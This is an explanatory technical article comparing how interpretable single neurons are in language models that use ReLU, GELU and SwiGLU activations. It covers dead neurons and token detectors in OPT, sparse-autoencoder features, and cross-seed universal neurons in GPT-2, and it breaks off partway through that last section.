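# Neuron interpretability compared across ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU language models

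## How a neuron works under ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU, and how its interpretability is measured

A large language model is a neural network that repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each prediction it computes many intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their research concerns neurons, the smallest parts of the network that could plausibly have their own meaning. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers disagree about why.

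A neuron's activation function is a fixed rule that turns the neuron's input into its output. Early language models mostly used ReLU, a later generation used GELU, and most current models use a gated function called SwiGLU. Developers made these changes to improve predictions, but the changes may also have made single neurons easier or harder to interpret, because the three functions allow quite different outputs.

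### From the residual stream to a neuron's activation

Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, where d is 768 in a small model and above 10,000 in a very large one. The network is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which processes each token separately. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

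The MLP layer expands the token's d numbers into a larger set of hidden units, traditionally 4d, and projects those back down to d. Each hidden unit is a neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron as detecting one direction and writing another. The dot product of the neuron's input weight vector with the residual stream gives a single number, the pre-activation, which is large when the stream points the same way as the weight vector. The activation function turns the pre-activation into the activation, and the neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the stream. For example, a neuron might detect a direction that stands for Ireland and write one that stands for Dublin.

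A neuron's output vector stays the same from token to token, and only its activation changes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", which pushes in one set direction with a strength that depends on the text.

Without an activation function, the layer's two matrix multiplications would equal a single one, so the extra hidden units would add nothing. Kunc and Kléma (2024) note in *Three Decades of Activations*, a survey of 400 such functions, that a network without a nonlinear activation function could typically model only a weighted sum of its inputs.

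### The same inputs under each function

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, has a softer edge:

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives this formula as the average output of a neuron that randomly passes x along with probability Φ(x) and outputs zero otherwise. A large positive input therefore passes through almost unchanged, a very negative one is reduced almost to zero, and one near zero passes through in part.

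SiLU, which many papers call Swish, has the same shape but uses the logistic curve σ in place of Φ:

SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The two are close relatives. Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate GELU by x · σ(1.702x), which is SiLU with a sharper bend. Here are two pre-activations, −1 and 2, under all three functions:

| Function | Input −1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 2 |
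| GELU | −0.16 | 1.95 |
| SiLU | −0.27 | 1.76 |

A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive. A GELU neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, because that requires a pre-activation that is exactly zero or so negative that the computer rounds the result to zero. GELU's negative outputs are small, with a minimum of about −0.17 at an input near −0.75, and they return towards zero as the input becomes more negative. SiLU's minimum is slightly lower, at about −0.28.

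Gating removes that floor. A gated neuron has two weight vectors on the input side and so takes two readings of the residual stream, a gate value g and an up value u. The gate value goes through an activation function, the up value stays as it is, and the neuron multiplies the two:

SwiGLU(g, u) = SiLU(g) · u

GeGLU puts GELU in the place of SiLU, and ReGLU puts ReLU there. The names for the parts vary between papers. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the common labels gate, up and down projection for the three weight matrices, while Gerstner and Schütze write "in" for what others call "up". With a gate of 2 or −1 and an up value of 3 or −3, the outputs are:

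| Gate | Up | ReGLU | GeGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5.86 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | −5.86 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

When the gate value is positive, a SwiGLU neuron's activation has the same sign as its up value and can be arbitrarily large in either direction. The neuron can therefore add a large positive or negative multiple of its output vector. Trained SwiGLU neurons use both signs, and each may have its own meaning, so researchers count them separately as the neuron's two poles.

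In the last row of the table, an activation of 0.81 came from two negative readings, while 5.28 came from two positive ones. The texts that produce these activations need not resemble each other, which makes it hard to interpret a neuron from its outputs alone. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, therefore sorts example texts by all four sign combinations of the two readings. Tools from the ReLU and GELU era list only the strongest activations, so they can miss a combination whose activations are weak but consistent.

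The sign of a gated activation is also partly a convention. If the up vector and the output vector are both negated, the neuron behaves the same, but all its activations change sign. A ReLU neuron has no such symmetry, so "fires positively" has a definite meaning for it.

### Which models use which function, and why developers switched

The original 2017 transformer, Google's first T5 models and Meta's OPT all used ReLU. Most studies of ReLU neurons in language models use the OPT family. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) notes that GELU is best known for its use in BERT and GPT. Pythia and BLOOM also use it. Of the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined in 2025, those from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families use SwiGLU, and the two Gemma models use GeGLU.

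The early evidence for GELU came from small networks, few of which processed language. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained image classifiers, a phone recogniser for speech and a two-layer network that tagged parts of speech in tweets. GELU did better than ReLU each time, usually by a small margin. The tagger's median error was 12.57% with GELU and 12.67% with ReLU. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the median error was 20.74% with GELU and 21.77% with ReLU.

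Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, trained versions of T5 with equal parameters and computation and compared their log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. ReLU reached 1.677, GELU 1.679 and SiLU 1.683. These scores are too close to rank, because shorter repeat runs of the same designs differed by several thousandths. The gated versions did clearly better, with 1.645 for ReGLU, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GeGLU. Even a layer that multiplies two linear projections of its input, with no activation function, reached 1.648.

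*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found the same pattern in models with 223 million parameters. The final loss was 1.865 for the standard transformer, 1.863 with GELU, 1.832 with ReGLU and 1.807 with GeGLU.

Nearly all of the measurable gain in these two experiments came from the multiplication, and the smooth edge contributed almost nothing on its own. This matters for interpretability because moving from ReLU to SwiGLU makes two changes at once. It replaces a hard edge with a smooth one, and it gives each neuron two readings of its input instead of one. A comparison between a neuron in OPT and a neuron in Llama reflects both changes, along with every other difference between the models.

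By 2022 the gain from SwiGLU still looked modest. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) planned the architecture of BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. In their test models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy over 27 tasks was 42.79% with GELU and 42.95% with SwiGLU, compared with 33.3% for guessing. BLOOM kept GELU because SwiGLU had at first run more slowly. The team later traced most of the slowdown to a hidden-layer width that ran inefficiently on the GPUs, and recommended SwiGLU for future models.

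Shazeer offered no explanation for why gating helps, crediting "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons poorly understood. Neuron interpretability was not a factor in any of these comparisons.

### Equal parameters, unequal numbers of neurons

The awkward width in the BLOOM tests was a side effect of keeping the comparison fair. An ungated MLP layer has two weight matrices, one from d numbers to 4d neurons and one back again:

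d · 4d + 4d · d = 8d² parameters

A gated layer needs three matrices, because each neuron has two input vectors and one output vector. With m neurons it has 3dm parameters. To match the ungated layer,

3dm = 8d², so m = 8d/3, or about 2.67d

Shazeer applied exactly this rule. His models had d = 768, and the hidden layer shrank from 3,072 neurons to 2,048.

At equal parameter count, a gated layer has a third fewer neurons than an ungated one, a difference that percentages hide. If a tenth of the neurons matter on some token, that is about 307 neurons in Shazeer's ungated layer and 205 in his gated one. But the gated layer has more poles that can carry a strong signal. Its 2,048 neurons have two each, or 4,096 in total, while the ReLU layer's 3,072 neurons have one each. Neither count is obviously the right denominator for "the share of interpretable neurons", and the choice can change a study's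 answer by a third in either direction. Developers of real models can also depart from the 8d/3 rule, which only keeps parameter counts equal.

### Why a concept might sit on one neuron, and why it might not

The usual argument that individual neurons might be meaningful comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). It rests on the fact that the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

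Two hidden units can represent two concepts, A and B, in different ways. Each concept can have its own unit, so that A alone produces the activations (1, 0) and B alone produces (0, 1). The concept directions can also be rotated by 45 degrees, so that A produces (0.71, 0.71) and B produces (−0.71, 0.71). If only matrix multiplications follow, both arrangements work equally well, because the next matrix can undo the rotation without losing information. It is then a mistake to ask what an individual unit means, because the units are no more special than any other directions in the activation space.

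Applying ReLU before rotating back leaves the first arrangement unchanged. In the second, B loses its negative part and becomes (0, 0.71), which rotates back to (0.5, 0.5), so an input that contained only B now looks like half A and half B. GELU causes a similar distortion because it turns −0.71 into about −0.17. The same reasoning applies to SwiGLU because the product in a gated neuron is also computed unit by unit, although a gated neuron can output a negative value that ReLU would set to zero.

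Training lowers prediction error, so it has some tendency to favour arrangements that avoid such damage. A representation whose individual coordinates have this special standing is said to have a privileged basis, and MLP neurons form such a basis. The residual stream should not have one, since no function acts on its coordinates one by one, but in practice its coordinates do carry special significance. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately.

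A privileged basis only makes it plausible that features align with neurons, and many neurons seem not to fit that pattern. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A much-cited neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a hypothetical language example in which 100 neurons each represent a feature of Python code and a feature of romance novels. Such sharing is puzzling because two concepts on one neuron pass through the same GELU and can interfere with each other.

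The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Concepts that share neurons interfere with each other only when they occur together, which is uncommon because most concepts are rare. For example, few paragraphs discuss both Python and romance novels.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a minimal case in which a single number stores two concepts. One can picture concept A raising the number and concept B lowering it. The positive part then recovers A and the negative part recovers B, with errors only when both occur. As the concepts become rarer, a decoder that uses ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in both, while any purely linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each. This resembles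 a SwiGLU neuron that has one meaning when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the same layer of small artificial networks. It also reported that neurons in the first MLP layer of real language models are often extremely polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that a simple rotation, like the 45-degree one above, makes every neuron respond to a mixture of concepts even when there are no more concepts than neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of polysemantic neurons, including the cat-and-car neuron, and that architectural flaws and weak tools made orderly neurons look tangled.

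Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) observes that whether a neuron is labelled monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. A neuron that fires on Lisbon, Oslo and Lima is polysemantic if each city is a separate concept, but monosemantic if the concept is capital cities. Any percentage of "monosemantic neurons" therefore depends on how concepts are defined.

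### Five yardsticks for "interpretable"

No study measures interpretability directly. Each measures a stand-in, and a stand-in that works for one activation function may be useless for another.

The oldest way to measure a neuron's interpretability is human judgement. A rater reads the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly and decides whether one idea covers them. In *Softmax Linear Units*, the raters did not know which model a neuron came from. These ratings can show that a person quickly finds a plausible reading for a neuron, but not that the reading holds for its weaker activations. They also miss concepts that don't align with any single neuron. *Softmax Linear Units* found signs that its redesigned activation function made some concepts easier to read while "hiding" others, which ratings of individual neurons would not detect.

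Explanation scores replace the human rater with language models. One model writes a description of the neuron, another uses only that description to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and the score measures how closely the predictions match the actual activations. This method scales to thousands of neurons and can show that a description helps predict activations. A low score is ambiguous because the neuron may have no clear meaning or the description may just be bad. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, note that automated descriptions of neurons often fit poorly and that earlier researchers saw them change with the dataset. Even a high score doesn't show that the network uses the feature described, as Shi and colleagues stress.

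Another measure is agreement across training runs. Researchers train the same architecture several times from different random starting points and look for neurons that fire on the same tokens in each resulting model. These are called universal neurons, and they are unlikely to be accidents of one run. Universality is evidence that a neuron responds to a real regularity, but not that a person can understand that regularity. The method would also miss a concept that recurs in every run as a mixture of neurons.

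The easiest measure to compute is the share of neurons whose activation on a given token is exactly zero, a form of activation sparsity. A neuron at zero contributes nothing to that token, which leaves fewer neurons to explain, but the measure doesn't show what the remaining neurons respond to. It is also nearly meaningless for comparing activation functions, because ReLU produces zeros by construction while GELU and SwiGLU almost never do. The zeros return when developers put ReLU back into a trained model. A zero can also be a bad sign, since a neuron that stays at zero on every token of a large test corpus is dead and has no meaning to find.

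In a removal test, researchers set chosen activations to zero and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. The test works the same way under every activation function, so it can be used on models whose activations are rarely zero. Tigges and colleagues used it on the weakest activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a SwiGLU model of this kind. The test shows how much the predictions depend on the removed neurons, but not what those neurons mean. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a version of it on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. Larger models therefore look simpler when measured by share and more complicated when measured by number.

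## ReLU models: dead neurons and n-gram detectors in OPT, and a one-layer model raters could not read

Because ReLU outputs exact zeros, researchers can call a ReLU neuron active or inactive without choosing a threshold. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) surveyed Meta's OPT models by recording only whether each activation was zero. They loaded one layer at a time, which let them run models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters on a single GPU. The conference version, published in August 2024, has the same main results.

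### Dead neurons in the first half of the network

Voita and colleagues collected more than 20 million tokens of text to look for dead neurons, whose activation is zero on every token. The text included Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Reddit and Hacker News posts, computer code, European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, biomedical abstracts and Stack Exchange. Some of it came from held-out parts of the datasets used to train OPT.

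In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had a higher share of dead neurons, and their living neurons fired less often. Within a model, living neurons fired least often in the layers with the most dead neurons.

Although OPT-66B's early layers are sparse, they still have many active neurons to interpret. One MLP layer has 36,864 neurons in OPT-66B and 3,072 in OPT-125M. If three quarters of an OPT-66B layer were dead, about 9,200 neurons would remain, three times as many as OPT-125M has in a whole layer.

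Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers have few concepts per neuron. These layers deal mostly with shallow patterns such as particular words, which are limited in number, so a wide layer can have a separate neuron for many of them. Later layers represent finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so the distinctions have to share neurons. This would explain why dead neurons are confined to the first half of the model and become more common with scale. Voita and colleagues fitted this hypothesis to the pattern, though, and did not count concepts in any layer.

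### Token detectors

The living neurons in the first half of the network were unusually specific. This part of the study used a smaller corpus of just over 5 million tokens. Voita and colleagues first counted how many different tokens were needed to account for 95% of a neuron's activations. In the largest models, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial proportion of neurons.

A neuron that fires only on the token "weather" might still ignore most occurrences of "weather" and respond to some narrower context. To be a token detector, a neuron also has to fire nearly every time its token appears. The full criterion has three steps:

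1. Select the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. For each selected neuron, keep the tokens on which it fires at least 95% of the time.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the tokens kept in step 2 together account for at least 95% of its activations.

Suppose "weather" occurs 1,000 times, and a neuron fires on 970 of those occurrences and 30 times on other tokens. The neuron passes because it fires on 97% of the occurrences and "weather" accounts for 97% of its activations. If it fired on only 600 occurrences, it would fail at step 2 even if it never fired on other tokens. The calculation excludes the beginning-of-text token because that token alone produces most of the activations of many neurons.

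OPT-66B has 5,351 token detectors by this rule, and smaller models have fewer. Most detectors cover variants of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". No single layer of OPT-66B detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together detect more than 10,000, because each layer mostly covers tokens that earlier layers did not. In the smaller models, the number of detectors rises over the early layers and then falls, while models with 13 billion parameters or more already have many in the first layer.

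Voita and colleagues applied the same 95% rules to trigrams, which are n-grams of three tokens, allowing each neuron up to 50 of them. Larger models again had more detectors, and the number of trigrams with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters.

The count of token detectors in OPT-66B, a ReLU model, is some of the firmest evidence that single neurons in a large language model can have one clear meaning. The method needs no human rater or written description, and it uses every non-zero activation, whereas older methods used only the strongest. It treats weak and strong activations equally, so a detector's rare activations on other text could in principle be its strongest. The larger limitation is coverage, because fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 1.2 million neurons in the model's first half, dead ones included, are token detectors. The count therefore leaves most of the living neurons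 unexplained.

### Detectors that remove the token they detect

To interpret the detectors' output vectors, Voita and colleagues projected them onto the vocabulary, which gives a score for every token that the vector would make more or less likely as the next one. Earlier researchers had mostly read the top of that list. Voita and colleagues also read the bottom, and often found the very tokens that had made the neuron fire. These are three detectors from OPT-66B:

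| Tokens that trigger the neuron | Among the tokens it promotes most | Among the tokens it suppresses most |
|---|---|---|
| title, titles, Title | holder, holders, sponsor | title, titles |
| weather, Weather | patterns, conditions | weather, Weather |
| school, schools, schooling | girl, boy, district | school, schools, School |

The promoted tokens are plausible continuations, as in "title holder", "weather patterns" and "school district". The suppressed tokens make sense because the residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing a prediction of the next one. Many detectors in OPT seem to subtract the current token's identity, whereas researchers had assumed that later additions simply buried it.

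For more than 80% of the token detectors, the output vector pointed away from the triggering tokens, compared with roughly half expected for random vectors. This tendency is easier to interpret with ReLU because the activation is never negative, so the neuron can only push in one direction. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the same output vector could remove information about a token in one text and add it in another.

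However, this evidence comes from the weights. Voita and colleagues did not test whether switching off the detectors made the current token's identity persist longer. Projecting an early layer's vector straight onto the vocabulary also skips the later layers, which may transform the vector before it affects a prediction.

### Positional neurons

Some neurons that looked almost dead fired only on the first few tokens of each text, whatever the text was about. This led Voita and colleagues to search for neurons that respond to position. They fed the models full-length passages of 2,048 tokens and calculated the mutual information between whether a neuron fired and the token's position. Mutual information is zero if the neuron fires equally often at every position, and it is higher the better position predicts firing. They classified neurons above 0.05 as positional.

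The clearest positional neurons oscillate, switching on and off at regular intervals along the text. Ten of them in the second layer of OPT-125M have evenly shifted ranges that together cover every position, with none redundant. Oscillating neurons are the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. Their positional neurons follow looser patterns. One, for example, never fires beyond a certain point and fires only sometimes before it.

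Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter models and found oscillating neurons after 300,000 training batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000. A model without built-in position information still developed positional neurons, but not oscillating ones.

Raters who label neurons from example texts may call a positional neuron polysemantic because the passages on which it fires share no topic, even though a single property, the token's position, explains its behaviour.

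### Could a dead neuron fire on other text?

Voita and colleagues were unsure that their dead neurons were completely dead, since a neuron might respond to a pattern too rare to appear in their 20 million tokens. They argued that this would only strengthen their case, because it would mean that the models have neurons dedicated to very specific concepts. The difference still matters for interpretability, because only a neuron that can fire needs an explanation.

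A neuron that stays silent for all 20 million test tokens may not be dead. As a rough estimate, if tokens are independent draws, a neuron that fires on one token in 6.7 million has about a 5% chance of staying silent throughout the test. The test would therefore detect most neurons that fire more often than that, but could miss rarer ones. OPT's training data had 180 billion tokens, so a neuron at this limit would have fired about 27,000 times during training, which is enough for it to have learned something. The estimate also assumes that the test text resembles the training text. A neuron for a language or file format missing from the test text could fire far more often in training and still look dead.

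Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, followed silent neurons through training. Their main model had six layers with 32,768 ReLU neurons each, and they counted a neuron as in use if it fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Silence over 8,192 tokens is much weaker evidence that a neuron is dead than silence over 20 million, but the smaller sample allowed them to measure continually. The last column below gives the average firing rate of the neurons in use, calculated by dividing the share of neurons active on an average token by the share in use.

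| Layer | In use in the first training batch | In use after training | Active on an average token | Average firing rate of neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 31% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 79.3% | 6.8% | 9% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 71.0% | 7.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 73.0% | 6.4% | 9% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 86.1% | 2.6% | 3% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 95.6% | 3.0% | 3% |

As in OPT, the silent neurons are concentrated early in the network. Nearly all of those in the first layer were active at the start, so most of the silence developed during training. Silent ReLU neurons can also become active. In the last layer, 12.2% of neurons were silent in the first batch but active by the end.

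Wild and Anderson then tested whether the silent neurons mattered. At step 50,000 of a million, they took the neurons that were silent in one batch, about 30% of the total, and fixed them at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy did not change measurably, but performance collapsed when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

This shows that the model can work without the silent neurons, but not that they never fire. The six layers have about 197,000 neurons, so the experiment removed about 59,000. If each of those would have fired once in 20,000 tokens, about three of them would have been active on an average token, alongside nearly 10,000 others. Removing them would barely change average accuracy, even if each one mattered for its own rare pattern.

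In OPT, Voita and colleagues found that living neurons fired most rarely where the most neurons were dead. By contrast, the living neurons in Wild and Anderson's first layer (the first row of the table) each fire on about 31% of tokens on average. A neuron that fires that often cannot be a detector for a handful of words, except perhaps extremely common ones. A large number of dead neurons in a layer therefore doesn't show that the remaining ones are specialised.

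### ReLU or the training recipe?

ReLU can produce dead neurons because its slope is exactly zero when a neuron's pre-activation is negative. A token that makes the pre-activation negative therefore contributes nothing to the neuron's weight updates. If this happens on every token, the prediction error can no longer correct the neuron's own weights. In the usual account, one unlucky batch pushes a neuron into this state. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) notes in its review of the field that developers adopted smooth activation functions partly to avoid dead neurons.

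The 350-million-parameter OPT model is an exception. It also uses ReLU, but it has no dead neurons and no comparable concentration of activations on a few tokens. Voita and colleagues point to the placement of layer normalisation, a step that rescales the model's vectors. This model applies it after each attention and MLP layer, while the other OPT models apply it before. A single exception can't prove that this is the cause, but it shows that ReLU alone is not enough to produce dead neurons.

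Wild and Anderson's results are also evidence that neurons don't die purely by accident. Few neurons stopped activating in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest and accidental damage should have been most likely. The large drop in active neurons came later. The share of first-layer neurons in use at the end of training also varied with the training settings, from 13.3% to 37.4% across four peak learning rates. Wider models left a larger share of neurons unused, while deeper ones tended to use more.

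A further experiment by Wild and Anderson casts doubt on the idea that the silent neurons are simply spare. In one run, the first layer used 7,455 of its 32,768 neurons. They then trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as it had used before. If the first layer had needed about 7,455 neurons for a fixed stock of shallow patterns, it should now have used nearly all of them. It used 1,364, or 18%, and the whole model performed substantially worse. Training seems to leave a certain fraction of the layer unused, whatever its width. This doesn't refute the explanation that Voita and colleagues gave for OPT, because the models were small and the experiment narrowed every layer at once.

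Training choices can also greatly change the sparsity of a single architecture. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained ReGLU models of up to 2 billion parameters with a penalty on the size of activations. Each MLP layer of their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons. An average of 911 were active on each token without the penalty, compared with fewer than 30 at the penalty they recommend. These averages don't measure how many neurons were dead.

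In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) traced neuron death to the optimizer, the algorithm that uses errors to update a model's weights. With Muon, a popular recent optimizer, some neurons in their SwiGLU models kept receiving tiny updates and stopped contributing. A modified optimizer that gave every neuron equal-sized updates prevented this. Results were broadly the same with squared ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and squares positive ones.

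Neurons can therefore die in models that don't use ReLU, and changing the optimizer can prevent this in a model whose activation function is closely related to ReLU. The figure of more than 70% is specific to OPT-66B and how Meta trained it, so a different ReLU model could have far fewer dead neurons.

The evidence for token detectors is narrower. Wild and Anderson, Cetin and colleagues, and Dewulf and colleagues all measured how many neurons were inactive, but none repeated the token-detector test. The test would work unchanged on current models with squared ReLU, such as those with the Nemotron-3 architecture that *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts. GPT-2, which uses GELU, also has early neurons tied to single tokens, so it is unclear whether ReLU causes the detectors.

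### Why the test has no direct equivalent for GELU or SwiGLU

If "active" meant non-zero in a GELU model, the model would have almost no dead neurons and almost no detectors, because nearly every neuron would be active on nearly every token. At a pre-activation of −3, ReLU outputs zero and GELU outputs about −0.004. GELU's slope there is about −0.012, so the neuron can still learn a little from that token.

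Counting a GELU neuron as active only when its pre-activation is positive gives a clear boundary, but it classes an output of −0.17 as inactive and an output of 0.01 as active. A SwiGLU neuron is even harder to classify because it has two inputs and can produce a sizeable output when both are negative. ReGLU is the exception among gated functions because its activation is exactly zero whenever the gate value is negative.

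Dewulf and colleagues had to use thresholds to define dead neurons in Rnj-1, a GeGLU model with 8.3 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as dead if its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median and a measure of its share in the weight updates was below 1% of the average for both input matrices. About 5,600 of the model's 524,288 neurons (1.1%) were dead, mostly in the first ten layers. They used four datasets spanning web text, code and mathematics, and at least 99.8% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were dead on all four. This is good evidence that these neurons are not specialized for one kind of text.

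The 1.1% still can't be compared with OPT's 70%. Dewulf and colleagues chose their thresholds because those values identified dead neurons well in their experiments, and other thresholds would give a different count. Their definition also compares each neuron with the rest of its layer, whereas a neuron in OPT counts as dead if its activation was always zero.

### A ReLU model whose neurons were unreadable

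Voita and colleagues saw ReLU as an aid to interpretability, writing that "exact zeros in the model are inherently interpretable". But the zeros can be of little help, as a much smaller ReLU model from the same year shows. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 ReLU neurons on 100 billion tokens of text. One of its neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

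Bricken and colleagues mainly wanted to find a better unit of analysis than neurons. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the 512 activations as a combination of 4,096 learned features, only a few of them active at a time. To compare the features with the neurons, one of the authors rated both without knowing which was which.

The rating covered the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one reads only the strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from them. The rater first formed an interpretation from all the intervals and from the tokens that the unit made more likely, and then gave points for:

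- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the activating tokens fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the promoted tokens fit it (0 to 3)
- if some promoted tokens did not fit, whether their effects were clearly separate in size from the rest (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3)

These add up to 15, but the maximum score is 14 because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens cannot earn the extra point. Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, but stressed that this cut-off was very subjective.

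The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Rating was slow, so the sample was small, with 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons combined. The only rater had helped develop the competing method, which is not ideal even with blinding. But the gap is very large, and an automated check also favored the features. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote descriptions of the units and then used them to judge which tokens each unit would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

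Individual examples are consistent with the scores. The autoencoder found a feature for Hebrew text, but no neuron had Hebrew among the examples that activated it most strongly. Another feature responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The neuron most correlated with this feature had a correlation of only 0.18 and also fired on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

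The results from OPT-66B and the one-layer model don't contradict each other, because the two models differ in many ways and were studied differently. A single MLP layer in OPT-66B has 72 times as many neurons as the whole of the small model, so far more neurons are available to respond to individual words. Voita and colleagues searched this huge population for neurons that met a strict rule, while Bricken and colleagues assessed typical neurons. A typical neuron in OPT might also score badly on Bricken and colleagues' rubric.

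Typical neurons in larger ReLU models have not clearly been easier to interpret. In a student project, *Interpreting Transformers through Activation Sparsity*, Smalling and Saberi used GPT-3.5 to look for themes in 298 selected neurons from a 220-million-parameter T5 model with ReLU. GPT-3.5 found themes for 117 of them (39%), but nearly all of those neurons had several unrelated themes.

Sparser activations did not solve the problem, even in the most extreme case. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, and individual neurons were still polysemantic. Superposition cannot explain this, because it needs several neurons to share a concept.

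They explain this with a small example. Suppose a text can be in one of four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token.

If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time:

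¼ · 0 + ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens:

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. The example is artificial, but an activation function cannot remove the pressure it illustrates. A language model with fewer neurons than useful distinctions can often predict better when each neuron has several meanings than when each has one and the remaining distinctions are ignored.

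The autoencoder's features are also the outputs of ReLU units, yet the rater found them mostly clear and the neurons largely unreadable. There were eight times as many features as neurons, and the autoencoder was trained with a penalty on activation. It was also trained to reconstruct the neurons' activations with the smallest squared error, which doesn't reward ambiguity the way predicting the next token does. Bricken and colleagues changed all of these together, so their comparison can't show how much each contributed, but they kept the activation function the same.

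## GELU models: universal neurons in GPT-2

Voita and colleagues searched OPT for neurons that met a strict rule. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) instead looked for universal neurons, which reappear when the same model is retrained from a different random start. They expected these neurons to be more likely than others to have a single meaning.

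### Matching neurons across training runs

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it uses GELU. Gurnee and colleagues studied replications of it, five of the small version and five of the medium version. Within each size, the five models differ only in the random seed of their training run. The matching had four steps:

1. Run 100 million tokens of text through the models and record every neuron's activation on every token.
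2. For each neuron in the first model, compute its correlation with every neuron in each of the other four models, and keep the highest value per model. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.
3. Repeat step 2 after multiplying each layer's activations in the other models by a random matrix, which turns every neuron into a random mixture of the real ones.
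4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2, and average over the four models.

The result is the neuron's excess correlation:

excess = average over four models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

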